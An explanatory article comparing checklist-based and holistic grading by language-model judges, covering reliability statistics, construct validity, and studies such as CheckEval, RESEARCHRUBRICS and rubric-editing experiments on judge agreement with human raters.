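# Checklist grading and holistic grading by AI judges: reliability and validity

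## What are checklist and holistic AI judges, and how do reliability and validity differ?

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade text written by a person or another model. Developers use AI judges because they are cheap and can grade answers that no program can check against a key, such as medical advice, legal memos, essays or chats about travel plans. Grading a new model's answers on *Prosa*, a benchmark of about 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, costs roughly two dollars (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026). Developers use the grades to rank models or to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Mistakes in grading therefore affect the rankings or the behaviour of the next model.

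A holistic judge gives one overall score or verdict. A checklist judge gives a separate verdict on each item in a list, and a formula combines the verdicts into a summed score. Each item is one narrow requirement or question, usually answered yes or no. Some judges give no score and instead pick the better of two answers, which is a pairwise judgment. Teachers distinguished between whole and itemized grading long before language models existed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), borrows three levels from educational assessment: holistic grading; "analytic" grading, which marks several dimensions on separate scales; and "atomic" grading, in which the evaluator answers whether a requirement is met rather than how well. The survey places MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models with marks from 1 to 10, at the holistic end.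 HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with items written by physicians, is atomic.

Researchers use "rubric" for both a checklist and a page of guidance that leads to a single mark, so a "rubric-based judge" in a paper may be a checklist judge or a holistic one.

### One answer, graded both ways

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, assembled short science answers from prepared sentences, which fixed the correct verdict on every item in advance. One question is how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. In one six-sentence answer, a refrigerant circulates through coils, cools as it expands, absorbs heat from the interior and gives off heat at the condenser. The answer doesn't mention a compressor or a valve, and one sentence wrongly describes evaporation as releasing heat into the interior rather than absorbing it.

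A holistic judge scoring from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) might give this answer a 3 because it is mostly right but has one bad mistake and two missing parts. This score is hypothetical, since Zhu collected no overall marks. Another judge could just as reasonably give the answer a 2 because it describes a refrigerator that heats its own interior. A reader couldn't tell from the score alone which consideration decided it.

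Five of the ten items on Zhu's list for the question are enough to show how checklist grading works. These are actual verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

| Item | Judge's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerant circulates through a closed loop | yes | yes |
| A compressor raises its pressure and temperature | no | no |
| The liquid passes through an expansion valve | yes | no |
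| Cold refrigerant absorbs heat from the interior | yes | yes |
| Absorbing heat turns the refrigerant into vapour | no | no |

The judge's total is 3 out of 5, but the correct total is 2 because the judge credited a valve that the answer never mentions. Anyone can find this error because each item has a separate verdict. But the checklist doesn't distinguish between omitting evaporation and getting it backwards, since the last item gets a "no" in both cases.

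### The summed score

Write $v_k$ for the verdict on item $k$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $w_k$ for the item's weight. The summed score is the points earned as a share of the points available:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

With equal weights, the refrigerator answer gets 3/5, or 0.6. Unequal weights let some items matter more. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used such scores to train models on medical and scientific questions, gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. If the compressor and the absorption of heat are essential, the loop and the vapour important, and the valve optional, the judge's three yes verdicts are worth 2.0 points out of 3.7, and the score is 0.54. Correcting the valve verdict would lower the score to 0.46.

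A negative weight turns an item into a penalty. Adding the item "has heat flowing into the interior" with a weight of minus 1 lowers the same answer's score to 1.0/3.7, or 0.27. The denominator stays at 3.7 because penalties don't add to the maximum score. Enough penalties would push the score below zero, so *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for building checklist judges, sets negative scores to zero. If a list has only penalties, the toolkit starts the score at 1 and subtracts.

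When a benchmark has many questions, evaluators must also decide how much each one counts. Malaquias Junior and colleagues divide the number of yes verdicts across the whole benchmark by the total number of items, so a question with twenty items counts twice as much as a question with ten. Averaging per-question scores would count the two equally. Adding up items also rests on assumptions, mainly that success on one item can make up for failure on another.

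### Four choices that comparisons mix up

If a study finds that a checklist judge does better than a holistic one, several things could explain the result. The checklist judge split the grade into separate verdicts, and it may also have had far more detailed guidance. The result could also depend on whether it graded the items in one call to the model or in many, and on the rule used to combine the verdicts.

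The experiment of Gunjal and colleagues shows how to pull guidance and splitting apart. In their baseline the judge sees only the question and the answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10. In what they call implicit aggregation the judge also reads the whole list of items, with a label for the importance of each, and still gives one mark from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation is the checklist judge proper, with a verdict per item and a weighted sum. From the baseline to the implicit design only the guidance changes. From implicit to explicit the list stays the same and the splitting changes. When they trained models on these rewards, the implicit design beat the baseline and came out strongest overall, ahead of the weighted sum. In that experiment, then, the benefit came from having the list in the prompt, and splitting the grade added nothing to it. (A model had written the lists with reference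 answers at hand, so they also carried a good deal of the correct content into the prompt.)

The design most commonly mistaken for a checklist judge is a holistic judge that has read the checklist. It gives one overall score, not a verdict on each item that can be added up. In WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, the judge reads a task-specific checklist as background and returns a single score from 1 to 10. The prompt in *Judging the Judges* (2026) lists the items without weights and asks for a single whole number from 1 to 5. The difference between the two designs can be large in practice. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, compares training with the two kinds of reward, and the model's answers grew to about twice the length under the summed reward.

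A judge can also rate each checklist item on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with a scale from 0 to 10 in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*.

Checklist judges also differ in how many items they grade per call. Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate call for each item, to keep the judge's impression of one quality from affecting its verdict on another. Malaquias Junior and colleagues send the whole list at once, which is cheaper. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on medical and scientific answers and found that the single call lowered the judges' accuracy in seven of eight settings. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, not of people. The smaller of their two judges also became more lenient when given the whole list. The size of the loss depends heavily on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge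 Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), moving from one item per call to two lowered the score of the judge Kimi K2.6 by 1.7 points on deep-research tasks and by 20 points on agentic coding, where the judge reviews the work of a model acting as a programmer.

Putting several *answers* into one prompt also saves model calls but has a similar problem. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had small models grade texts in batches of 25, then reshuffled the batches. On two of the three tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, between 11 and 22% of the decisions changed.

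The rule for combining verdicts may matter least, at least when it is close to a weighted average. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) keeps the items and verdicts fixed and varies only the weighting and grouping. No scheme was consistently better, and one gain that did appear was 0.27 percentage points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more drastic rule, under which an answer gets credit for a group of items only if all of them hold. This prevents easy points from offsetting a critical failure in the same group.

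| Design | Separate verdicts? | What the judge reads besides the answer | Calls per answer | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare holistic judge (Gunjal and colleagues, baseline) | no | the question | one | the judge |
| Holistic judge with the list (Gunjal and colleagues, implicit) | no | the question and all items | one | the judge |
| Checklist judge, one call (Malaquias Junior and colleagues) | yes | the question and all items | one | a formula |
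| Checklist judge, item by item (Rao and Callison-Burch) | yes | the question and one item | one per item | a formula |

The last two rows differ in more than cost: a judge that works item by item never sees the whole list.

### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a grade stays the same when something that shouldn't matter changes. Psychologists who study tests treat every observed score as a true score plus random error, and define reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true scores. A reliability of 1 means the scores contain no random error, and 0 means all of their variation is random error.

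The simplest test of reliability is to run the same judge again with the same prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its verdict can change between runs. Zhang and colleagues had the judge assess each answer on each item five times and counted how often any two of the five verdicts matched. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, calls this kind of reproducibility "consistency, not correctness". Replacing the judge with another model tests agreement between judges, which is what most papers on checklists report.

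A reliable judge should return the same grade under two instructions that mean the same thing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a case in which GPT models seemed to hold moral preferences much like people's, but many of those preferences reversed when other researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Zhang and colleagues use a stricter test. They instruct the judge to be conservative, neutral or permissive and count the verdicts that stay the same under all three instructions. Because these instructions differ in meaning, a verdict that changes between them may only show that the answer was a borderline case.

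A judge that does well on one of these tests can still do poorly on the others. Zhu points out that repeated runs of one prompt measure the noise from random word choice but keep the prompt's wording the same, so a judge could give the same verdict on every run and still change it when the prompt is paraphrased.

Reliability also depends on which answers the judge has to grade. If they are all about equally good, there is little true variation, and even small errors outweigh it. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and found that KR-20, a coefficient that reflects how strongly the items of a checklist rise and fall together, went from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. On the real answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones, so the judge's errors do not explain why it was only about 0.52.

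### Kappa, alpha and rank correlation

Raw agreement flatters judges who say yes to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$ and the agreement $p_e$ that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each says yes, and asks how much of the remaining distance they covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two judges who agree on 90% of verdicts have a kappa of 0.80 if each says yes half the time, because chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Their kappa is only 0.44 if each says yes nine times in ten, because chance would then produce 82% agreement. In one study, Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade the reports of AI research systems item by item. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts with a kappa of 0.53, which implies that chance would have produced about 54% agreement.

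Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of judges and with missing grades. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The user chooses how to count disagreement. On yes/no items, every mismatch counts in full. On a scale from 1 to 5, squaring the differences makes a 4 against a 5 count one-sixteenth as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted versions of kappa can also count small differences less than large ones.

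Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures only how similarly two judges order the answers. It is 1 if their orders are identical and 0 if one order has no overall tendency to match or reverse the other. If one judge marks every answer one point lower than another judge does, their rank correlation is 1 even though they never give the same mark.

These differences make it unsafe to compare values across scales. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 chatbot conversations on which the judge marked factual accuracy as yes or no and rated other items, including naturalness, on a graded scale. For accuracy, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time, with an ordinary kappa of 0.642. On the graded items, it matched the label exactly only 38 to 58% of the time. Yet naturalness has a higher kappa than accuracy, 0.719, because weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.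 Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the two kinds of item by these values. The same problem arises when comparing a kappa between checklist verdicts with a correlation between overall marks. A fair comparison converts both judges' output into the same decision on the same answers, such as pass or fail, and computes the same statistic for both.

### Construct validity

A construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure, such as helpfulness or good legal work. Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support interpreting the score as a measure of that quality. It therefore applies to an interpretation of the score rather than to the judge itself. For example, the same summed score could be a fair measure of whether an answer covers the required facts but a poor measure of whether it would help a patient.

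Consistent judges can share an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count the falsehoods that cooperating AI agents asserted. The scoring counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake, which is useful behaviour, was counted as hallucinating. When the researchers scored the labels of three capable judges in the original way, they got the same error. A better judge, or more judges, would not have helped, because the fault was in the question.

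Lin cites a stricter requirement from measurement theory, that a change in the quality must cause a change in the score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests judges with edited texts. Some edits leave the construct alone and should not change the verdict, while others change the construct slightly and should change the verdict too. Across seven judges, the index for keeping the verdict when it should not change was 0.945, and the index for changing it when it should was 0.319, so a study that measured only stability would have rated these judges very highly.

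Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, treat a list of items as a measuring instrument and repeat the textbook rule that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. More grading can reduce only random error.

### A worked example with invented numbers

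Imagine that someone could measure the construct perfectly. Let $R$ be a judge's reliability and $\rho$ the true correlation, meaning the correlation that the judge's scores would have with the construct if all random error vanished. The correlation that a study actually observes is lower:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho\,\sqrt{R}$$

Random error in the scores lowers the observed correlation. With a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation could not exceed 0.71, even if the true correlation were 1.

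Now give a holistic judge a reliability of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.9: erratic, but aimed at the right thing. Give a checklist judge a reliability of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.6, so that it is steady and somewhat off target. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $n$ grades:

$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}$$

For four holistic grades that is 2/2.5, or 0.8.

| | Reliability | True correlation | Observed, one grade | Observed, average of four |
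|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic judge | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Checklist judge | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

All of these inputs are invented and show only what is possible. The checklist judge is far more consistent than the holistic judge but measures the construct less well. Averaging barely helps it because its grades contain little random error, and it cannot exceed 0.6 no matter how many grades are averaged.

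If the checklist judge's true correlation in this example is raised to 0.7, its observed correlation with one grade per answer is 0.66, slightly above the holistic judge's 0.64. With four grades per answer, the holistic judge has the higher observed correlation, 0.80 to 0.69. Researchers who grade every answer once could therefore pick the judge with the lower true correlation, although that judge is the better choice for anyone who can get only one grade per answer. Real studies also compare judges with human ratings, whose random error lowers every observed correlation further.

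Averaging reduces only errors that are independent from one grade to the next. Suppose half of the holistic judge's error variance is common to all four grades, perhaps because of a bias toward long answers. The average then correlates at 0.71 with the construct instead of 0.80, and adding more grades cannot raise the correlation above 0.73. If the four grades share all of their error, the correlation stays at 0.64. Repeated runs of a single model are the most likely to share errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, pooling three to nine votes from the same judge changed six judges' results on deep-research tasks by at most 1.2 points. Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict over fifteen random batches, and it still differed from the verdict on the same text graded alone in 8 to 18% of cases.

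## Do checklists make AI judges agree with one another, and does that bring them closer to people?

Averaging a checklist's many small judgments of an answer, like averaging several overall grades of it, helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) attribute disagreement between AI judges to two features of rating scales. First, a quality such as fluency covers spelling, grammar, formatting and readability, and judges weigh these differently. Second, the scale points are vague, so models differ on where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. A yes-or-no question such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" asks about one thing and has no middle points to interpret.

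Adding up the answers should then remove some of the remaining noise. Suppose a judge gets each of $n$ items wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently. The random error in its share of yes verdicts has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

With an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.30 for one item and 0.06 for 25 if the errors are independent. Adding items helps less when errors are correlated. If the errors on any two items correlate at 0.2, perhaps because one misreading of the answer affects several verdicts, the standard deviation for 25 items is 0.14, and adding more items cannot bring it below 0.13.

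Judges can also share errors with one another, which raises their agreement without bringing the summed score any closer to the truth.

### CheckEval

Lee and colleagues compared checklists with rating scales on two datasets: SummEval, which contains machine-written news summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and Topical-Chat, which contains rated conversational replies. They wrote a few yes/no questions for each quality, then used GPT-4o to add variants and filter out duplicates and off-topic questions, which left 20 to 35 questions per quality. A text's score was its share of yes answers. The main baseline was G-Eval, a widely used prompt that asks for one rating per quality. Twelve models served as judges, from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo.

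Lee and colleagues report that the checklist raised average agreement between judges by 0.45, which matches the mean gain in Krippendorff's alpha over all the groups of judges they tested on the two datasets. They also give Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, and its mean gain over the same groups is only 0.23.

Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's ratings into yes/no verdicts by splitting the scale in two, to check whether the yes/no format alone explained the gain. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa should be nearly identical on complete yes/no data, but for the three largest open models on Topical-Chat, the converted ratings have an alpha of 0.01 and a kappa of about 0.58. Something other than disagreement, perhaps missing or unreadable outputs, is probably lowering G-Eval's alphas, so the kappas look like the safer comparison.

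| Judges | SummEval: ratings | SummEval: converted ratings | SummEval: checklist | Topical-Chat: ratings | Topical-Chat: converted ratings | Topical-Chat: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Three large open models | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Three GPT-4 models | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Three small open models | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

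(Fleiss' kappa. Each converted figure is the higher of two ways of splitting the scale.)

On SummEval, judges agree with one another clearly more when they use the checklist, even after the ratings are converted. On Topical-Chat, most of that advantage disappears. Among the three judges that best matched human ratings under each method, agreement is 0.58 with the converted ratings and 0.57 with the checklist. Small models disagree with one another in either format.

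Even the kappas are not fully comparable. The checklist's alpha and kappa are almost identical, which suggests that Lee and colleagues measured agreement on single items. The G-Eval figures measure agreement on whole ratings. Agreement on summed checklist scores might be higher or lower than agreement on the items.

The paper's other reliability claim is that checklists lower variance. This is the variance, across the twelve judges, of the correlation between each judge's scores and human ratings, not the variance of the scores themselves. It fell from 0.0100 to 0.0019 on SummEval (a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.04) and from 0.0220 to 0.0043 on Topical-Chat (0.15 to 0.07). Much of the drop comes from improvement in the weaker judges. On SummEval, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.24 to 0.41, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Developers who can only run a small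 model therefore have the most to gain from checklists.

Lee and colleagues also had three people answer the relevance questions for 100 summaries, about 10,000 answers each. Kappa was 0.53 among the three people, and 0.49 among the three people and the three large models together. Among the large models alone, kappa on relevance was 0.88 over the full dataset. If kappa for the mixed group is roughly the average over its pairs, and the 0.88 also holds for the 100 summaries, then kappa between a model and a person was about 0.35. This rough estimate suggests that, on the same narrow questions, the models agreed with one another far more than people did, but agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

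### Yes/no items and partial credit

A frequently cited argument for yes/no items comes from *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark tests "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 items, all written and reviewed by people. Nine annotators and three AI judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

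Sharma and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with people using macro F1. For each possible verdict, F1 combines how often people agree when the judge gives that verdict with how often the judge agrees when people give it. Macro F1 is the average of these scores. The judges scored between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two.

But Sharma and colleagues produced the two-level verdicts by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" in the three-level verdicts, so the judges never answered a yes/no question. Every match on three levels is still a match on two, and every mix-up between "partially" and "not" becomes a match, so raw agreement could not fall. It is also easier to get a high macro F1 with two classes, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common classes and about 0.33 with three. The result shows that judges and annotators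 disagree a great deal about partial credit, but it doesn't show that a judge gives better verdicts when the question is yes or no.

Merging the grading levels to remove partial credit lowered the three research systems' scores by 6 to 8 points but did not change their ranking.

Grading a yes/no item also requires deciding whether a half-met requirement counts. Sharma and colleagues counted it as a no, and AI judges seem to do the same when the item leaves this open. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares three AI judges with human experts on whether research plans satisfy checklist items. The judges agreed with the experts 89 to 98% of the time when the experts saw a violation, but only 22 to 49% of the time when the experts considered the item satisfied. The paper's likely explanation is that the judges and the experts treat partial fulfilment differently. All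 three judges were too strict by the experts' standard, so a vote among them would not correct the error.

### One call for each item or one for the whole list

Grading several items per call lowered accuracy in the experiments described earlier, most of all on agentic coding. But Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in a pilot, and put many questions in each prompt to save money. Han and Kim (2026) report in *Agreement Without Alignment* that, in earlier work on essay scoring and instruction following, grading each item in a separate call tended to improve agreement with people.

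The broadest comparison is in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). Three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave verdicts on 5,003 pairs of a text and an item, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels. They did this once with an item per call and once with the whole list. Some individual results moved, but the main conclusions did not. In both modes, on all seven sets of texts with graded items, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The whole-list runs cost a little under half less for two of the judges and about a fifth less for DeepSeek. (They took place eight days after the others, so a silent model update could have affected the comparison.)

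These results are compatible if the loss in accuracy depends on how much the judge has to keep track of. CheckEval's texts are short summaries and chat replies. Reviewing a programming agent's work is a much longer job, where saving a few calls can greatly reduce accuracy. Separate calls don't eliminate the gap between judges and people in either case.

### Rewriting the items that judges disagree on

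When judges disagree on a checklist item, its wording may be ambiguous. Rewriting those items might therefore improve the checklist without paying for human labels. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used 400 summaries from SummEval, 360 replies from USR (a set of human ratings for Topical-Chat) and 1,000 cases from HealthBench.

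In HealthBench, an AI grader applies physicians' criteria to a chatbot's replies, and the benchmark's meta-evaluation checks that grader against physicians. Each case pairs a reply with one of 34 recurring criteria. Several physicians decide whether the reply meets the criterion, and their majority verdict is the reference. One criterion, for example, is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. Sharma and colleagues cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for HealthBench's grader. The three inexpensive judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study matched the physicians' majority on 70 to 80% of a sample of these cases. The physicians also disagree among themselves, which limits how well any judge can do.

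Han and Kim used Opus 5.5 as an editor to split the original guidance for SummEval and USR into clauses. They counted each of HealthBench's 34 criteria as a clause, which made 75 in all. The five judges then gave a verdict on every clause for a fifth of the data, set aside for this purpose. Han and Kim counted how often the ten possible pairs of judges disagreed on each clause. For each quality, they picked the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five but no more than half, and had Opus rewrite each one once. They gave Opus the cases on which the judges had disagreed, along with the judges' reasons. Where all five judges had agreed on some passes and some failures, Han and Kim attached those cases as examples.

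Almost any edit might raise agreement, so a rise after these edits wouldn't prove that finding the contested clauses mattered. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that adding examples and context raised agreement between AI and human graders, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. As a control, Han and Kim had Opus follow the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of clauses (23) drawn at random from those it had not selected. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and decided to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. With six versions of the guidance and five judges, the study took 129,770 requests.

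| Dataset | Alpha, edited minus original | Alpha, edited minus random edits | Agreement with people, edited minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

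(Brackets hold 95% intervals. Agreement with people is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR.)

On SummEval, the repair increased agreement among the judges. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and the random edits produced almost none of that gain. Agreement with the expert ratings did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the criteria. The fall on HealthBench was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons.

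The missing gain on SummEval is weak evidence that the judges came no closer to the experts. Han and Kim compared the experts with the mean of all five judges, and averaging had already removed much of the disagreement between them. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one judge, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the five-judge mean a reliability of 0.87 before the edits and 0.90 after. Even if all of the new agreement had moved the judges towards the experts' view, the correlation with the experts should have risen by less than 2%, from roughly 0.50 to 0.51. The interval in the table easily includes a gain of that size. Han and Kim ran no test for equivalence and warn against reading their result as evidence of no change.

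The comparison with the random edits is less favorable to the idea. On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after editing the contested clauses than after editing the random ones: 0.494 against 0.516 on SummEval, 0.659 against 0.665 on HealthBench and 0.735 against 0.748 on USR. None of these differences is significant, though the one on SummEval comes very close. Han and Kim's explanation is that an ambiguous clause has several readings, and the judges' verdicts contain no information about which one the human annotators had in mind. When the editor settles on a reading, the judges converge on it, but it may not be the one the annotators used.

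The null results on HealthBench and USR are harder to interpret. On HealthBench, the edits changed only 5 of the 34 criteria. Those five covered 15% of the test cases, and none had examples attached. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities. Three of the five judges were also Claude models, like the editor, and may have interpreted its wording the same way. Changes in agreement between judges also didn't match changes in each judge's stability across runs. After the edits on SummEval, Opus and Sonnet changed their own ratings between runs more often.

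Han and Kim also tested setting out the guidance as a list of clauses without rewriting it. Alpha fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench, and hardly changed on USR. So the list format by itself doesn't produce agreement. This doesn't test CheckEval's method, though, because the judges still graded summaries and chat replies holistically, with one score per quality.

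In a trial run before the main study, Haiku and Luna agreed on a wrong verdict. On the HealthBench criterion that forbids follow-up questions, both passed a reply made up entirely of them. Haiku's verdict was a pass even though its explanation correctly concluded that the reply should fail.

### What judges agree about

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tried to measure directly whether AI judges agree because they recognise quality or because they share a blind spot. Their clearest evidence comes from 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, each rated every answer on three qualities. The first, task quality, rests on constraints that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two, linguistic acceptability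 and hallucinations, as subjective.

| Quality | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Judge–person as share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality (verifiable) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the two subjective qualities, the judges agree with one another about as much as people do, but they agree with people much less. Someone who looked only at the first two columns would wrongly conclude that the judges were as good as people.

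Each correlation in the table compares one rater with one other rater. The mean of three people's ratings contains less random error than one person's rating, so a judge's ratings correlate better with the mean. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared the judges with the mean of all three people, the correlation for task quality would have been 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two people, and the judges would have appeared to beat human raters.

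Their matched-reference method removes this advantage when the comparison does use an average. They hold out one rater, average the ratings of the other two, and compare both the judge and the held-out rater with that average. They express each correlation $r$ as an angle, $\arccos|r|$, so that 0° means perfect correlation and 90° means none. For task quality, the judges are at 60.7° and the held-out person is at 56.4°, a gap of 4.3°. The gap is 11.0° for linguistic acceptability and 9.3° for hallucinations. The best single judge did as well as a held-out person on task quality but clearly worse on the other two.

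The table also allows an estimate of how far the judges and the people are rating the same thing. The standard correction for random error on both sides divides the correlation between judge and person by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal agreement:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{\text{judge–person}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{judge–judge}}\; r_{\text{person–person}}}}$$

This gives rough estimates of the correlation between the judges' shared view and people's shared view: 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. Adding judges to a panel removes the differences between judges but does not change this correlation. Mukherjee and colleagues observed this in their panels, which converged on the judges' shared view rather than the human one.

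The pattern in this study offers some support for checklists, although the judges gave ratings rather than checklist verdicts and only one quality was verifiable. If judges come close to people on questions with a checkable answer, then turning a vague quality into checkable items should help, provided the items cover what people care about.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern with newer judges and mostly English texts. They compared the three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. On the graded verdicts where Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's, given the item and the correct label. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, human raters chose one of the top two levels for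 36% of the verdicts, while Jev and the language models each did so for at most 4.2%.

Part of this gap may come from the instructions rather than the models. The human raters had each benchmark's own guidelines, while the judges read versions that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote, which may omit conventions the raters knew. On four of the six sets with several raters per text, the judges' average agreement with the human label was higher than one rater's agreement with the others. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because the label averages one more rating than the target used for each rater. Mukherjee and colleagues designed their method to avoid this mismatch.

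### Dropping the items that judges disagree on

Checklist items that the judges disagree on can also be removed. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improves agreement with people. On JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark, removing items with low agreement between judges raised kappa with the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

Their filter replaces a stricter rule that keeps an item only if all judges agree on every answer. That rule throws away good items by accident. With three judges who each err 5% of the time and ten systems to grade, a perfectly clear item has only about a 21% chance of surviving. Chen and colleagues instead estimate how likely the judges are to be unanimous on an item:

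$$\hat q = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

$n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of answers that the judges graded on the item, and $n_{\text{agree}}$ is the number on which they all gave the same verdict. An item with 18 unanimous verdicts out of 20 scores 0.86, and one with 9 out of 20 scores 0.45. The filter keeps items that score above a chosen threshold. This step uses no human labels, so the comparison with human labels is a fair check on it.

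Dropping items worked where rewriting them did not, but the tests used different datasets and measures, so the contrast may not mean much. One possible explanation is that dropping a doubtful item avoids the risk Han and Kim describe, of committing every judge to a reading that the annotators didn't share. Another is that the dropped items were harder. Judges tend to split on hard items, and the majority verdict on them is more often wrong. Removing them therefore raises average agreement with people on the remaining items, just as removing the hardest questions from an exam raises the average mark. The kappa of 0.743 measures the judges' accuracy on a shorter and probably easier list. It doesn't show whether the total score on that list is a better measure of good legal work than the total on the full list.

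The hard items are unlikely to be a random sample. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, AI judges agreed with people on 78 to 84% of comparisons about whether a plan addresses the requirements, but on only 50 to 66% of those about clear execution. If the judges also disagree with one another more often about execution, a filter that drops the items they disagree on will mostly remove questions of that kind. In a hypothetical list of 12 factual items and 8 that call for judgment, dropping six of the judgment items would unintentionally cut their share of the score from 40% to 14%.

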